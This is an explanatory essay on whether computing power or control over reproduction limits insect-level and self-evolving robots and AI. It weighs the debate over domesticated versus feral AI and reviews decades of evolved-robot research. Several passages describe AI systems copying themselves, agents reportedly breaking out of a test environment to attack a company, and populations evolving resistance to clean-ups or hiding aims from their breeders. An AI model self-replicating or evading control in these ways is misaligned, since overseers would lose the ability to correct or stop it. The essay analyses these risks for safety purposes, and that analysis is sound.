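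The inputs to this estimate are rough. The full map that Wang and colleagues describe has 50 million synapses, or about 360 per neuron instead of 1,000. If fly neurons fire as rarely as Carlsmith thinks human ones do, the total falls by another factor of 10 to 100. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out updating the neurons between signals. Ye's chip updates all 166,700 neurons 10,000 times a second, and his equations take about seven arithmetic steps for each update. That comes to around 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second, not counting the delivery of signals.

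These corrections partly cancel out. The level of detail makes a much bigger difference, and the 2018 paper warns that such simple neurons are almost certainly not realistic enough. The table also includes Moravec's figure and the two more detailed models from Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to repeat evolution.

| Assumption | FLOP/s per neuron | Fruit fly | Honeybee |
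|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's comparison with the retina | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 1,000 synapses, 10 signals a second | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Most detailed models | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> |

If a computer made for robots, such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, can sustain 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s (a round figure chosen for the example), then by the signal-counting estimate it has about 1,000 times the processing power needed to simulate a bee's brain and 10,000 times that needed for a fly's. If the simulated neurons need realistic electrical behaviour, it has about ten times the power needed for a bee. With the most detailed models, it is about a thousand times too slow for a bee.

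There is some evidence that models with simple neurons can capture much of what a brain does. Ye cites simulations based on the fly's wiring that predicted how it feeds in response to tastes, and experiments confirmed the predictions. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that most models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. Animals probably depend on it when they are hungry or frightened.

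Current robots can therefore probably carry enough computing power to match an insect. But a computer's speed doesn't establish what a robot can do. Moravec's scale would put the same computer well past a mouse and slightly ahead of a monkey, though current robots lack the abilities of either animal.

### Cheap to run and hard to find

An insect can find food, escape predators and navigate unfamiliar places without human help. Robots can outperform insects at tasks their designers chose, but no robot has this general ability, even though, by Moravec's estimate, powerful enough processors have existed since 1999.

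The number of neurons an animal has is a poor guide to what it can do. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and simulating it should take only about 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s, even with realistic neurons. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models with simulated bodies could reproduce specific behaviours. The main shortage is data, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly one affects another or how the connections change with experience.

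Moravec points out that an insect's nervous system seems to be wired from birth, and that a few hundred million bits of genome, or a few tens of megabytes, are enough to specify it. But evolution had to find that particular genome, so an insect's brain can take little processing power to run and still be extremely hard to discover.

Copying the wiring of a real fly avoids the search, much as starting from ready-made legs did for the walking robots, but the copy still needs a suitable body. A fly's nervous system evolved to control six legs and two wings and to interpret signals from a fly's eyes and hairs. If an engineer connects it to wheels and a camera, much of it will have no matching limbs or sense organs. Ye's simulated fly has no outputs to muscles so far. Its input was pictures of handwritten digits, and a separately trained program used its activity to identify 87 per cent of them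 correctly. That is a useful test of the chip, but little evidence of whether the network could run a robot. The connections are also fixed, so this fly can't learn.

The shortage of capable robots may make harmful ones seem further away than they are. Moravec describes customers who returned robots that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. These customers wanted at least six months between mistakes. He also notes that insects routinely take lethal risks. A swarm of robots could get by with a level of reliability that no customer would accept, but it would need some way to replace its losses.

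### The hardware overhang

A more worrying explanation for the lack of insect-like robots is that computing power is already plentiful and only a method is missing, such as a better way for robots to learn. If so, the method would run on computers people already own as soon as someone found it. Writers on AI call this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang.

Without an overhang, the first system that works might need one of the world's largest computers. Its makers could run only one copy, and everyone else would have to wait for hardware to get cheaper, which would give people time to see the danger and respond. With an overhang, the first system that works needs only a small share of the available hardware, so its makers can run thousands of copies almost immediately. Past progress gives little warning of this, because it shows how slowly the old methods improved.

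For example, suppose somebody discovers a controller that has the general competence of a bee and needs 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. A data-centre chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s could run up to 100,000 copies at once, or fewer if memory ran short. The copies would not need to be trained separately. Animals have to learn individually, as Moravec observed in 1998, but what one robot has learned can be copied directly into another. He expected factories to train a program once, on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, and then copy the result into any number of robots. Carlsmith gives figures for an image-recognition program that took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train and uses about 10<sup>10</sup> to classify a picture, so the computing used to train it could have classified about a billion pictures.

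This argument is about what would happen after a discovery, and is no reason to expect the discovery soon. If Moravec was right about insects, computers have had enough processing power for insect-level robots for 27 years, and nobody has found the method that would use it. That method may be very hard to find, or it may depend on several discoveries.

The argument also depends on people finding the method without much computing. That's doubtful for methods based on learning or evolution, which usually take far more computing to produce a controller than to run it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that progress in AI tends to keep pace with researchers' access to faster hardware. If that still holds, the first successful systems may take a lot of computing to produce, and progress towards them may be more gradual than the overhang argument suggests.

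Each copy of a robot also needs a body, and 100,000 controllers in a data centre can't consume crops without bodies. The overhang argument applies more directly to software. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that a language-model system running on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, had copied itself to another computer in an experiment. The system copied only software, and the copy ran on a machine that people had already built.

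## The view that control over reproduction matters more than processing power

In *How we built a robot that can evolve* (2015), Fumiya Iida made a stronger promise than his colleague Brodbeck did. He said evolving robots like the "mother robot" they had built are "still, and will always be, within our expected boundaries and control". He argued that robots differ from living creatures because engineers build technology piece by piece and learn why each piece works.

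That reason doesn't support "always". Iida also praises the mother robot for producing shapes and movements that human engineers would be unlikely to think of, so understanding the cubes and motors didn't let anyone predict the robots' designs. Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering. People design the process that designs the robots, and they have less influence over the result than if they had designed the robots themselves.

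These robots stayed under control because they couldn't reproduce. Only the mother robot, in a laboratory run by people, could make more of them. Iida says the offspring are too simple to become mothers for now, but he sees no reason why later ones couldn't. His claim therefore holds only while people decide what to build, and he says that such machines would need careful monitoring. He mentions computing only as the limit on how many generations a simulation can run.

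*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* is by a biologist whom John McCarthy and two other scientists once tried to persuade that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The biologist thinks this can't happen unless computers copy themselves with no human help and keep getting better at it. On this view, more speed can't make up for lacking that ability, and a program that improves itself hasn't reproduced.

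### Breeding and going feral

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this view in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), in reply to AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that AI development in a competitive market meets three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Since natural selection usually produces creatures that put their own survival first, he expects it to produce selfish AI as well.

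Boudry and Friederich accept the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows from them. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient. Puppies differ in temperament and partly inherit it, and breeders kill or refuse to mate the ones that attack people. The three conditions can be met no matter who does the selecting, but who selects largely determines which traits spread.

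Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed by themselves have gone feral. Current AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Current robots are domesticated too. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) reports that people chose which walking robots with self-powered legs to build, and assembled the best three-, four- and five-legged designs.

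Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. An army could select AI systems for killing, much as people have bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich would still call the result domesticated. They claim only that selection by people doesn't push towards selfishness unless people want selfish machines or fail to notice them.

They do think it would be dangerous if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, as feral animals compete for food. But unsupervised copying need not lead to blind evolution. Most computer viruses make identical copies of themselves, so there is no variation for selection to act on, and an intelligent system might plan its successors instead of leaving them to chance.

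One objection is that a clever machine could work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that a machine with selfish aims to hide is already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. For evolution to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They add that deception might lead to catastrophe in some other way, and that it would then be little comfort that natural selection wasn't the cause.

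### The case that evolvable AI is close

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI and robotics researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Their April 2026 paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They think it may emerge soon.

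The abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, describes one example used to support this view, a program called Tierra. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses the winners. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites. Tierra dates from around 1990, when, by Moravec's account, the computers available for robot research ran at about a million instructions a second. So this kind of evolution needs very little processing power, although Tierra's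 programs were confined to that environment and never became formidable.

That is one reason to think that the ability to evolve could matter before human-level intelligence does. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but still manipulates the mammals it infects. It also argues that AI and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take something that people need to survive. It does not say how quickly this would happen.

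The three researchers also object to the comparison with farm animals because breeders have selected animals and plants for traits that don't make them harder to control, such as the taste of the milk or the size of the corn. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at escaping.

Some robots already have traits of this kind. The walking robots keep going after they lose a leg, and the detached leg can roll back to the others. This is useful outdoors, but it also makes the robots harder to disable by breaking them.

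Their argument about evasion is stronger, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose, and one in 10,000 carries an inherited change that helps it survive clean-ups. A clean-up removes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 resistant ones remain, so the resistant share has risen from 0.01 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the same clean-up runs again, about 950 ordinary copies and 24,000 resistant ones remain, a resistant share of 96 per cent.

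Two rounds of very good control have therefore bred a population that escapes it half the time. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. AI might evolve resistance to control faster, because it wouldn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains, a language model could work out which function it needs to survive, then find and add the code for it. This is why the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute.

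### Boudry's answer and the reply

Boudry replied in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) in Quillette, and PNAS published a condensed version of his argument as a commentary in July. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thinks the three researchers overstate how close it is.

They had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is edging towards an ecosystem. This system picks a coding program from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry seems right to object that this is breeding, because people wrote the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming problems, and success on them largely determines which programs have offspring.

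Müller and his co-authors also argue that nobody has central control over AI that anyone can download. Copying and modifying it takes few resources, and companies, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Boudry compares this to the history of dog breeding, in which thousands of people followed their own preferences without a plan. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. That may be true of the typical system, but a single dangerous lineage is enough to cause a disaster, and one is more likely to emerge when more people are modifying AI.

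Boudry responds to the point about cognitive ability by arguing that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. The comparison is weak because nothing that makes a program better at chess helps it copy itself, whereas an agent selected for finding its way around computer networks would be acquiring a skill that does.

The two sides are closer on what would happen after an escape. Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and that people would find it very hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He admits that humans wiped out several large animals, but says that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because harm can be large and impossible to stop even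 if it doesn't kill everyone.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer partly with the precautionary principle, which holds that where damage could be irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. They say that any claim about timing deserves only modest confidence, and they give no date. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers, including the one by Air and colleagues. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce that ability, but say it could allow an ecosystem to start.

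The strongest point in the reply repeats an earlier argument about testing. People can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare and catastrophic fault. Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If 100,000 copies each face a comparable situation once a day, that allows up to 30 failures a day. With ten times as much computing, testers could run ten times as many simulated tests and cut that figure to 3, provided the simulation is accurate.

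Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misjudges a dog gets one bad dog or litter, not 100,000 identical copies. He also points out that precaution can do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents.

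A reader's comment on Boudry's essay brings up a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a good counterexample to the idea that people have current AI fully under control. It isn't yet evolution, which would also require altered copies that pass on whatever helped them escape.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would check five things about an AI system: whether it can create new copies by itself; whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist in later versions; whether it has ways of producing variation; whether anything, such as a benchmark or the market, favours some variants over others; and what it can reach, for example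 through a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

They would also require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, and would allow release only under conditions such as a ban on agents obtaining cloud computing for themselves. Most of these "thresholds" are prohibitions or requirements, and none has a number attached, but they turn a dispute about analogies into questions an inspector could answer.

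Processing power has a minor place in this literature, and physical robots are rarer still.

| Source | On computing | On physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Boudry and Friederich | Feral systems would compete for it | Mention evolutionary robotics as an application of natural selection |
| The April 2026 abstract | Even very simple systems produce cheating and parasitism | Lists AI with bodies, and AI that writes code for robots, among current trends |
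| Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* | Tierra's programs compete for memory and processing time | Nothing; the AI examples are all software |
| Müller and colleagues' reply | Nothing on amounts | Nothing |
| Rana and Singh | Agents should not obtain cloud computing by themselves | Name robots as one way for an agent to act on the world |

### Keeping robot reproduction in one place

Eiben and colleagues had already proposed safeguards for self-evolving robots in 2021. The main one is a reproduction centre, a single facility with the printers and assembly machines, so that no robot can reproduce anywhere else. Staff could count the robots, limit how many the centre makes in a day, and stop evolution by shutting the centre down.

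The centre would also give people several chances to reject a design. They could test a new genetic description for safety before building the robot, and delete it if it failed. If it passed, they could build the robot and screen it before releasing it.

Eiben and colleagues also consider giving robots fixed values, for instance so that they don't try to reproduce independently. But mutation could remove such a value just as it can change the length of a leg, so the screening would have to check that every new robot still had it.

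Another safeguard is to make robots depend on an ingredient and control its supply. Processors are an obvious choice because robots can't make them. If robots found a way to reproduce outside the centre, which Eiben and colleagues consider very unlikely, they would still run out of processors.

They think robots are more likely to evade monitoring by ceasing to report their data, and suggest requiring a recorder like the one in an aircraft. People might also undermine the controls. If big eyes or pleasant sounds make people fond of a robot, somebody may give it extra energy, let it reproduce, or refuse to switch it off. Selection could favour those features even if no robot intends to manipulate anyone.

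These measures suit robots much better than software. In the clean-up example, resistance spread because the survivors multiplied back to a million between rounds. A robot that avoids capture can't multiply unless it gets back to the machines that make more robots. If the population can't regrow, even imperfect control will eventually remove it, though more slowly.

Selection can still work through the centre, however, because the centre copies the designs of robots that pass the screening. If a harmful behaviour improves a robot's score and the screening misses it, the centre will spread that behaviour with people's approval. Central reproduction is therefore a good defence against runaway multiplication but a weaker one against harmful adaptation.

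More computing power could help people control evolving robots. Eiben and colleagues would like to simulate how a robot population would develop so that people could intervene early, and they list limited processing power among the practical obstacles. Some uncertainty would remain on any computer, because the robots would interact with each other in surroundings that nobody fully knows. Eiben and colleagues note, though, that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being exact.

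The greatest difficulty may be that central control conflicts with the technology's purpose. Eiben and colleagues expect people to use evolving robots in deep mines, on the seafloor and on other planets, where the robots could adapt on site without direct human oversight. A reproduction centre on another planet would still centralise reproduction, but nobody would be there to switch it off.

### How cheap computing affects control

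The price of computing affects how many people can let something reproduce, so processing power isn't entirely separate from control over reproduction, though people who see reproduction as the main danger tend to treat it that way. Suppose that each person able to run a self-copying AI system has a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing it, by accident or on purpose. If only 1,000 people have a powerful enough computer, one release is likely about every thousand years. If ten million people have one, there will be about ten releases a year. These numbers are invented, but the risk rises as more people can run such a system, even if nobody becomes more careless.

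On the other hand, every processor has an owner who wants it for something else. A self-copying program has to take computing power from someone who pays for the electricity and may notice that the machine has slowed down. This limits programs that need a lot of computing power, because the theft of a whole data-centre chip is obvious. But a program that needs 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, the rough estimate for a bee's brain, would take only 0.001 per cent of a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and the owner would probably never notice. Faster hardware weakens this protection, because the same program takes a smaller share of each machine.

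Cheap computing makes evolving software harder to control, because more people could start an uncontrolled population and such a population is easier to overlook. A hobbyist with a fast computer can also evolve thousands of robot designs in simulation, but each physical copy still needs motors, a battery and someone or something to assemble it. A workshop owner is much more likely to notice missing motors than a data centre owner is to notice the loss of a thousandth of a per cent of computing capacity.

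## What more computing has bought in evolving and training robots

Computers have become vastly faster since researchers began evolving simulated robots in the 1990s. If slow computers were the main obstacle, evolved robots should have improved enormously too. Early and recent robots are fairly easy to compare because much of the work has used the same task, getting a simulated body to move across the ground or towards a light.

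### Sims's virtual creatures

Karl Sims set the standard for evolving simulated creatures in 1994, while working for Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company. His creatures were made of jointed blocks and lived in a simulated world with realistic physics. Each creature's genes were a set of building instructions that could repeat. One instruction for a leg segment could produce several legs with several segments each, and every copy had its own small control circuit. Mutation could add instructions, so a creature's descendants could have more parts than it did.

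A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations. Each creature was tested for perhaps ten simulated seconds, and the best fifth survived and had offspring. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel computer. Separate runs selected for swimming, walking, jumping and following a light. The results, which existed only on the computer, included water snakes, paddlers with flippers, hoppers, and creatures that crept like inchworms.

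Within six years, the same experiment could run on a home computer. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. A run of the same size took four to eight hours. Cheaper computing had opened the experiment to far more people, but it produced much the same creatures as before, including swimmers, many of them snake-like, and some crawlers.

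Many of Taylor and Massey's difficulties came from scoring creatures by distance. Some swimmers gave one hard push and then drifted to a halt. Early in a run, when most creatures barely moved, one push was enough to win, and the population often got stuck with this strategy because no easy mutation led to a repeated stroke. Other creatures folded themselves up at the start and unfolded during the test, which shifted their centre of mass without really moving them along. A faster computer allows longer tests, which favour creatures that keep moving. But however long the test, Taylor and Massey could not be sure that a creature would continue in the same way afterwards.

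Extra computing gave them a clearer benefit in the physics simulation. A simulator advances in small time steps, usually 0.05 seconds in theirs, and a violent movement could cause errors that grew until the creature's parts flew in all directions. Shorter steps make this rarer but require more computing to simulate the same length of time.

### The first evolved robots that somebody built

*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) describes the GOLEM project, which built physical robots from designs evolved in a computer. Runs began with 200 machines that had no parts. Mutation added bars, artificial neurons, and motors that lengthened or shortened a bar. Nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a neural circuit first had to form and connect to a motor. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations and involved about 100,000 tests. According to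 HPCwire's *SCIENCE & ENGINEERING NEWS* (2000), the computation took several days.

The successful machines had around 20 parts and no sensors, so they could repeat a movement but couldn't react to anything. A 3D printer produced three of them, with working joints, in 12 to 22 hours each, and people snapped in the motors. One crawled as far as its simulated version. The other two covered less than 40 per cent of the simulated distance, even after allowing for their smaller size, because their limbs slipped.

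Lipson and Pollack sometimes used a 16-processor computer, and they noticed that the population then drifted towards simpler machines. Simple machines finished their tests sooner than complicated ones, so they also reproduced sooner. Making every machine wait for the whole generation to finish would avoid this, but it would leave processors idle.

They described the evolution program and printer together as a primitive replicating robot, and thought "many, many further steps" remained before the technology could become dangerous. Similar steps were slow to follow, although computers kept improving.

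### Why longer runs stopped helping

Seventeen years later, Lipson, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues tried to explain the lack of progress. Their 2017 paper, *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, noted that surveys of evolved robots showed no significant growth in size or complexity since Sims, whose creatures averaged about six segments. They wrote that many researchers had privately run into the same difficulty but few had published it, presumably because the field gives little credit for negative results.

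They hypothesize that a body and its controller adapt so closely to each other that changing the body breaks the controller. Suppose a four-legged robot has evolved to swing each leg with just enough force to land it in front of the body. A mutation then lengthens its legs. This would let it walk faster, but the controller still applies the old force, which is too weak to swing the longer legs, so the robot flounders. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm tests the robot once and discards it because it scores badly, and a faster computer would only make the same algorithm discard good bodies at a higher rate.

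Cheney and colleagues call the remedy morphological innovation protection. It gives a robot with a new body time to adapt its controller. The algorithm counts the generations since each robot's body last changed, and a robot can be replaced only by one that performs better and has had no more time to adapt. At first, therefore, a robot with a new body competes only with others whose bodies are just as new. Its controller accumulates mutations while it is protected, and if it still performs badly as it ages, the algorithm removes it.

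The experiment compared methods of evolving simulated soft robots made of up to 125 cubes, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscles. Each robot's score was the distance it travelled, measured in cube widths. Each method had 30 runs of 5,000 generations.

| What the algorithm protected | Distance after 1,000 generations | Distance after 5,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.0 | 21.7 |
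| New bodies | 25.9 | 32.0 |

The last 4,000 generations took four-fifths of the computing. They added 23 per cent to the distance when new bodies were protected, but only about 3 per cent when they were not, which could have been chance. Protection might have helped merely by keeping the population more varied, so Cheney and colleagues also tried protecting new controllers instead of new bodies. Those robots reached a distance of only 22.0, which was not significantly better than the ordinary method.

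With the ordinary method, the robots' overall shape tended to stop changing after about generation 50. New bodies that started out worse than their parents later overtook them only 1.4 times per run with that method, compared with 77 times with protection.

These figures fit the hypothesis well, but they come from one type of robot, and perhaps an easy one. A soft robot's control is spread through its body, and each muscle cube needs only its own timing. Adding a leg to a rigid robot with a central controller would also require new wiring in the controller. In harder trials, where a neural network controlled the robot using feedback, protection helped a great deal only after Cheney and colleagues stopped counting a change to fewer than 20 per cent of the cubes as a new body.

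Computing power was not what limited the ordinary algorithm after the first thousand generations. The improved algorithm could use the same computing power, so spare capacity can go unnoticed until better methods are available.

### Thirty seconds on a laptop

A better method can also greatly reduce the computing needed, at least for a simple robot. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, designed a walking robot in under 30 seconds on a laptop, with ten attempts. They write that evolutionary methods had needed days of supercomputing to design robots that still worked once built.

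The difference comes from how much information each test provides. Evolution changes a design at random, and a test then shows only whether the result is better or worse. Matthews and colleagues used a differentiable simulator, which also calculates how each detail of the design affected the result.

Such a simulator works out every moment of the robot's movement from the previous moment using smooth formulas. If a small change in one number always produces a small change in the next, calculus can trace the effects through the whole chain. The computer first runs the simulation forwards and records the robot's speed. It then works backwards, step by step, to find how much that speed would have changed if each number in the original design had been slightly larger. These rates of change are called slopes, and the full list of them is the gradient. The program then adjusts every number at once:

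new value = old value + step size × slope

If enlarging a certain hole in the body by a millimetre would make the robot slightly faster, and moving a certain muscle forward by a millimetre would make it slightly slower, the next design has a larger hole and has that muscle further back.

The robot started as a flat rectangle with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. The program could move and resize the holes and move the muscles, which makes 64 × 3 + 64 × 2 = 320 adjustable numbers. Working backwards gives all 320 slopes from a single simulation. Estimating them by changing one number slightly at a time and repeating the simulation would take 320 extra simulations for each revision, or 2,880 for all nine.

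The first random body jiggled in place. After nine revisions, it moved at half a body length per second. Matthews and colleagues repeated the process from 99 other random bodies, and the average final speed over all 100 trials was 0.45 body lengths per second. The best of ten random designs hardly moved. The process consistently produced two or three backward-slanting legs, although the program didn't specify legs.

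The physical robot was a simple silicone block about five centimetres wide. A tube from an external air supply inflated all its muscles together twice a second. It had no sensors, so it could not respond to its surroundings. Matthews and colleagues covered the floor with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulation, and placed the robot between two rails to keep it straight. Each simulation covered just over one second of movement.

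The method also has limits that a bigger computer wouldn't remove. Following slopes leads to the best design nearby, but there may be a much better one elsewhere. The method also needs features that can change gradually. A hole can shrink by a tenth of a millimetre, but a robot can't have a tenth of a motor or battery, so the method has no slope to follow when deciding whether to add one. Most useful robots consist largely of parts that can't be added gradually.

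The choice of body can also save computing by making the controller easier to find. In *A good body is all you need* (2021), Powers, Grindle and colleagues simulated a two-wheeled robot with two light sensors and a controller with only two adjustable numbers. The robot had to reach a light from four starting positions. They tried 6,561 sensor arrangements with 14,641 controllers each, or 96 million combinations. Together with their other tests, this took 564,786 processor-hours, or 64 years on one processor.

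With the sensors in the usual symmetrical places, 0.18 per cent of the controllers succeeded from all four positions, compared with 12 per cent with the best arrangement, which was lopsided. Random guessing would take about 560 tries on average to find a successful controller with the first body and eight with the second, so moving two sensors would speed it up as much as using a computer 67 times faster. In a separate test, a search that could adjust only the controller of the symmetrical robot never found one that worked from all four positions. The search did significantly better when it could move the sensors too.

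### Ten million robots

Large computers have let researchers train a new controller for every new body. That solves the problem Cheney and colleagues described, but it takes a lot of computing. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (Strgar, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) lists about 50 earlier experiments. The four that trained a separate controller for each body, all published between 2019 and 2021, tested between 1,000 and 13,000 designs, fewer than the 30,000 in one of Sims's runs. Researchers had evidently used some of the growth in computing to test each body properly instead of testing more bodies.

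Strgar and colleagues used both evolution and gradients. They simulated 10,000 robots at the same time on four Nvidia H100 chips, graphics processors that can do thousands of similar calculations at once. Each robot was a flat network of up to 453 springs, and a neural network controlled the active ones. They used evolution for changes that have no slope, or gradient, such as adding or removing pieces of the body, and used gradients to train the controller. The controller started from random values and got 35 rounds of training, each based on four seconds of simulated movement. They then deleted the 10,000 worst performers among parents and offspring.

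After 1,000 generations, a run had covered ten million designs, while the largest earlier experiment had covered at most 600,000. The run's simulated practice totaled about 44 years (10 million × 35 × 4 seconds), more than 4,000 times the three and a half days in Sims's run (30,000 tests of ten seconds each).

The extra practice produced agile robots, some of which could cross rough ground. It also produced bodies that were easier to train. In later generations the best robots still barely moved before training but moved much further after it, even though no robot inherited anything its parents had learned. Earlier experiments were too small to show this effect so clearly.

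But the robots didn't become more complex. On flat ground, the average body shrank from 176 springs to 63 over the 1,000 generations, and the largest from 363 to 84. Smaller bodies may have been slightly easier to control, and a fixed mutation rate may have made it harder to add useful features to large ones. A flaw in the score was also partly responsible. Evolution produced "leaning towers", tall bodies that rocked until they toppled over in the right direction. Once these existed, growing taller and falling further was an easier way to raise the score than learning to walk.

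Sims had faced the same trick thirty years earlier and dealt with it by letting each creature collapse before its test began. Testing ten million designs does not fix a bad scoring rule, and a larger search may well find the loophole sooner. This is a drawback of cheap computing for anyone worried about harmful adaptation, because it also makes it easier for a search to find side effects that nobody thought to penalise.

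For the physical robot, Strgar and colleagues ran separate experiments with smaller bodies and at most two active springs. They built one of the evolved designs and operated its springs by hand in the evolved sequence. It moved 0.8 body lengths in five cycles, slightly more than the 0.6 in simulation. The robot was far simpler than those the four chips could simulate.

### One controller for every body

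Training a new controller from scratch for every body is wasteful if the bodies have a lot in common. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) trained a single controller that could operate almost any body in their simulation. Much as Cheney and colleagues did in 2017, they say the field has made surprisingly little tangible progress since Sims despite exponential growth in computing. They blame this partly on having to relearn control for each new body.

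The robots were three-dimensional frames of springs with light sensors, and their task was to move towards a light over rough ground. The controller was a neural network with about 620,000 adjustable numbers. It had an input for every possible sensor and an output for each of 1,648 possible springs, and the program ignored those a given robot lacked. Eight H100 chips trained it for 1,400 rounds. Each round used 8,192 new random bodies, each with its own terrain and light, for a total of about 11.5 million different bodies.

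At four seconds per body, the training came to about a year and a half of simulated practice. That is roughly a thirtieth of what Strgar and colleagues had used a year earlier for simpler robots, though it excludes the computing later used to evolve the bodies. Most of the reduction came from sharing what the controller had learned.

Evolution could then test a new body without training it first. The population contained 8,192 robots, and three-quarters of them reproduced by recombination. Roboticists had tended to avoid recombination because they assumed that mixing two machines would hardly ever produce one that worked, and Strgar and colleagues had got slightly worse results with it in two runs. The mixtures were viable here because the controller could already operate nearly any body.

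Strgar and Kriegman encountered a new problem, which they call diversity collapse. When the controller stayed frozen, evolution filled the population with slightly different copies of whichever bodies the controller suited best. The collapse also happened when the controller and the bodies developed together from the start, because the controller got more and more practice on the most common bodies, which gave them a further advantage. Strgar and Kriegman solved this by returning the controller to its original trained state in each generation and training it for 60 more rounds on the current population. The robots then became better and more varied.

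This is progress, because the robots had hundreds of independently driven parts, compared with about a dozen in Sims's, and one controller served them all. But the goal was the same as three decades earlier, when Sims also evolved creatures that moved towards a light, on slower computers.

| Work | Computer | Designs tested | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, 1994 | 32 processors of a parallel computer | About 30,000 | Swim, walk, jump or follow a light |
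| Lipson and Pollack, 2000 | Up to 16 processors | About 100,000 | Crawl on flat ground |
| Matthews and colleagues, 2023 | One laptop | 10 | Walk in a straight line |
| Strgar and colleagues, 2024 | Four H100 chips | 10 million | Move in one direction, sometimes over rough ground |
| Strgar and Kriegman, 2025 | Eight H100 chips | About 11.5 million in training, then populations of 8,192 | Move towards a light over rough ground |

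The number of designs is a poor measure of what the robots could do. The laptop robot and the robots from the four H100 chips had similar tasks, although the H100 robots worked on harder terrain and had far more complicated bodies.

### The newest work

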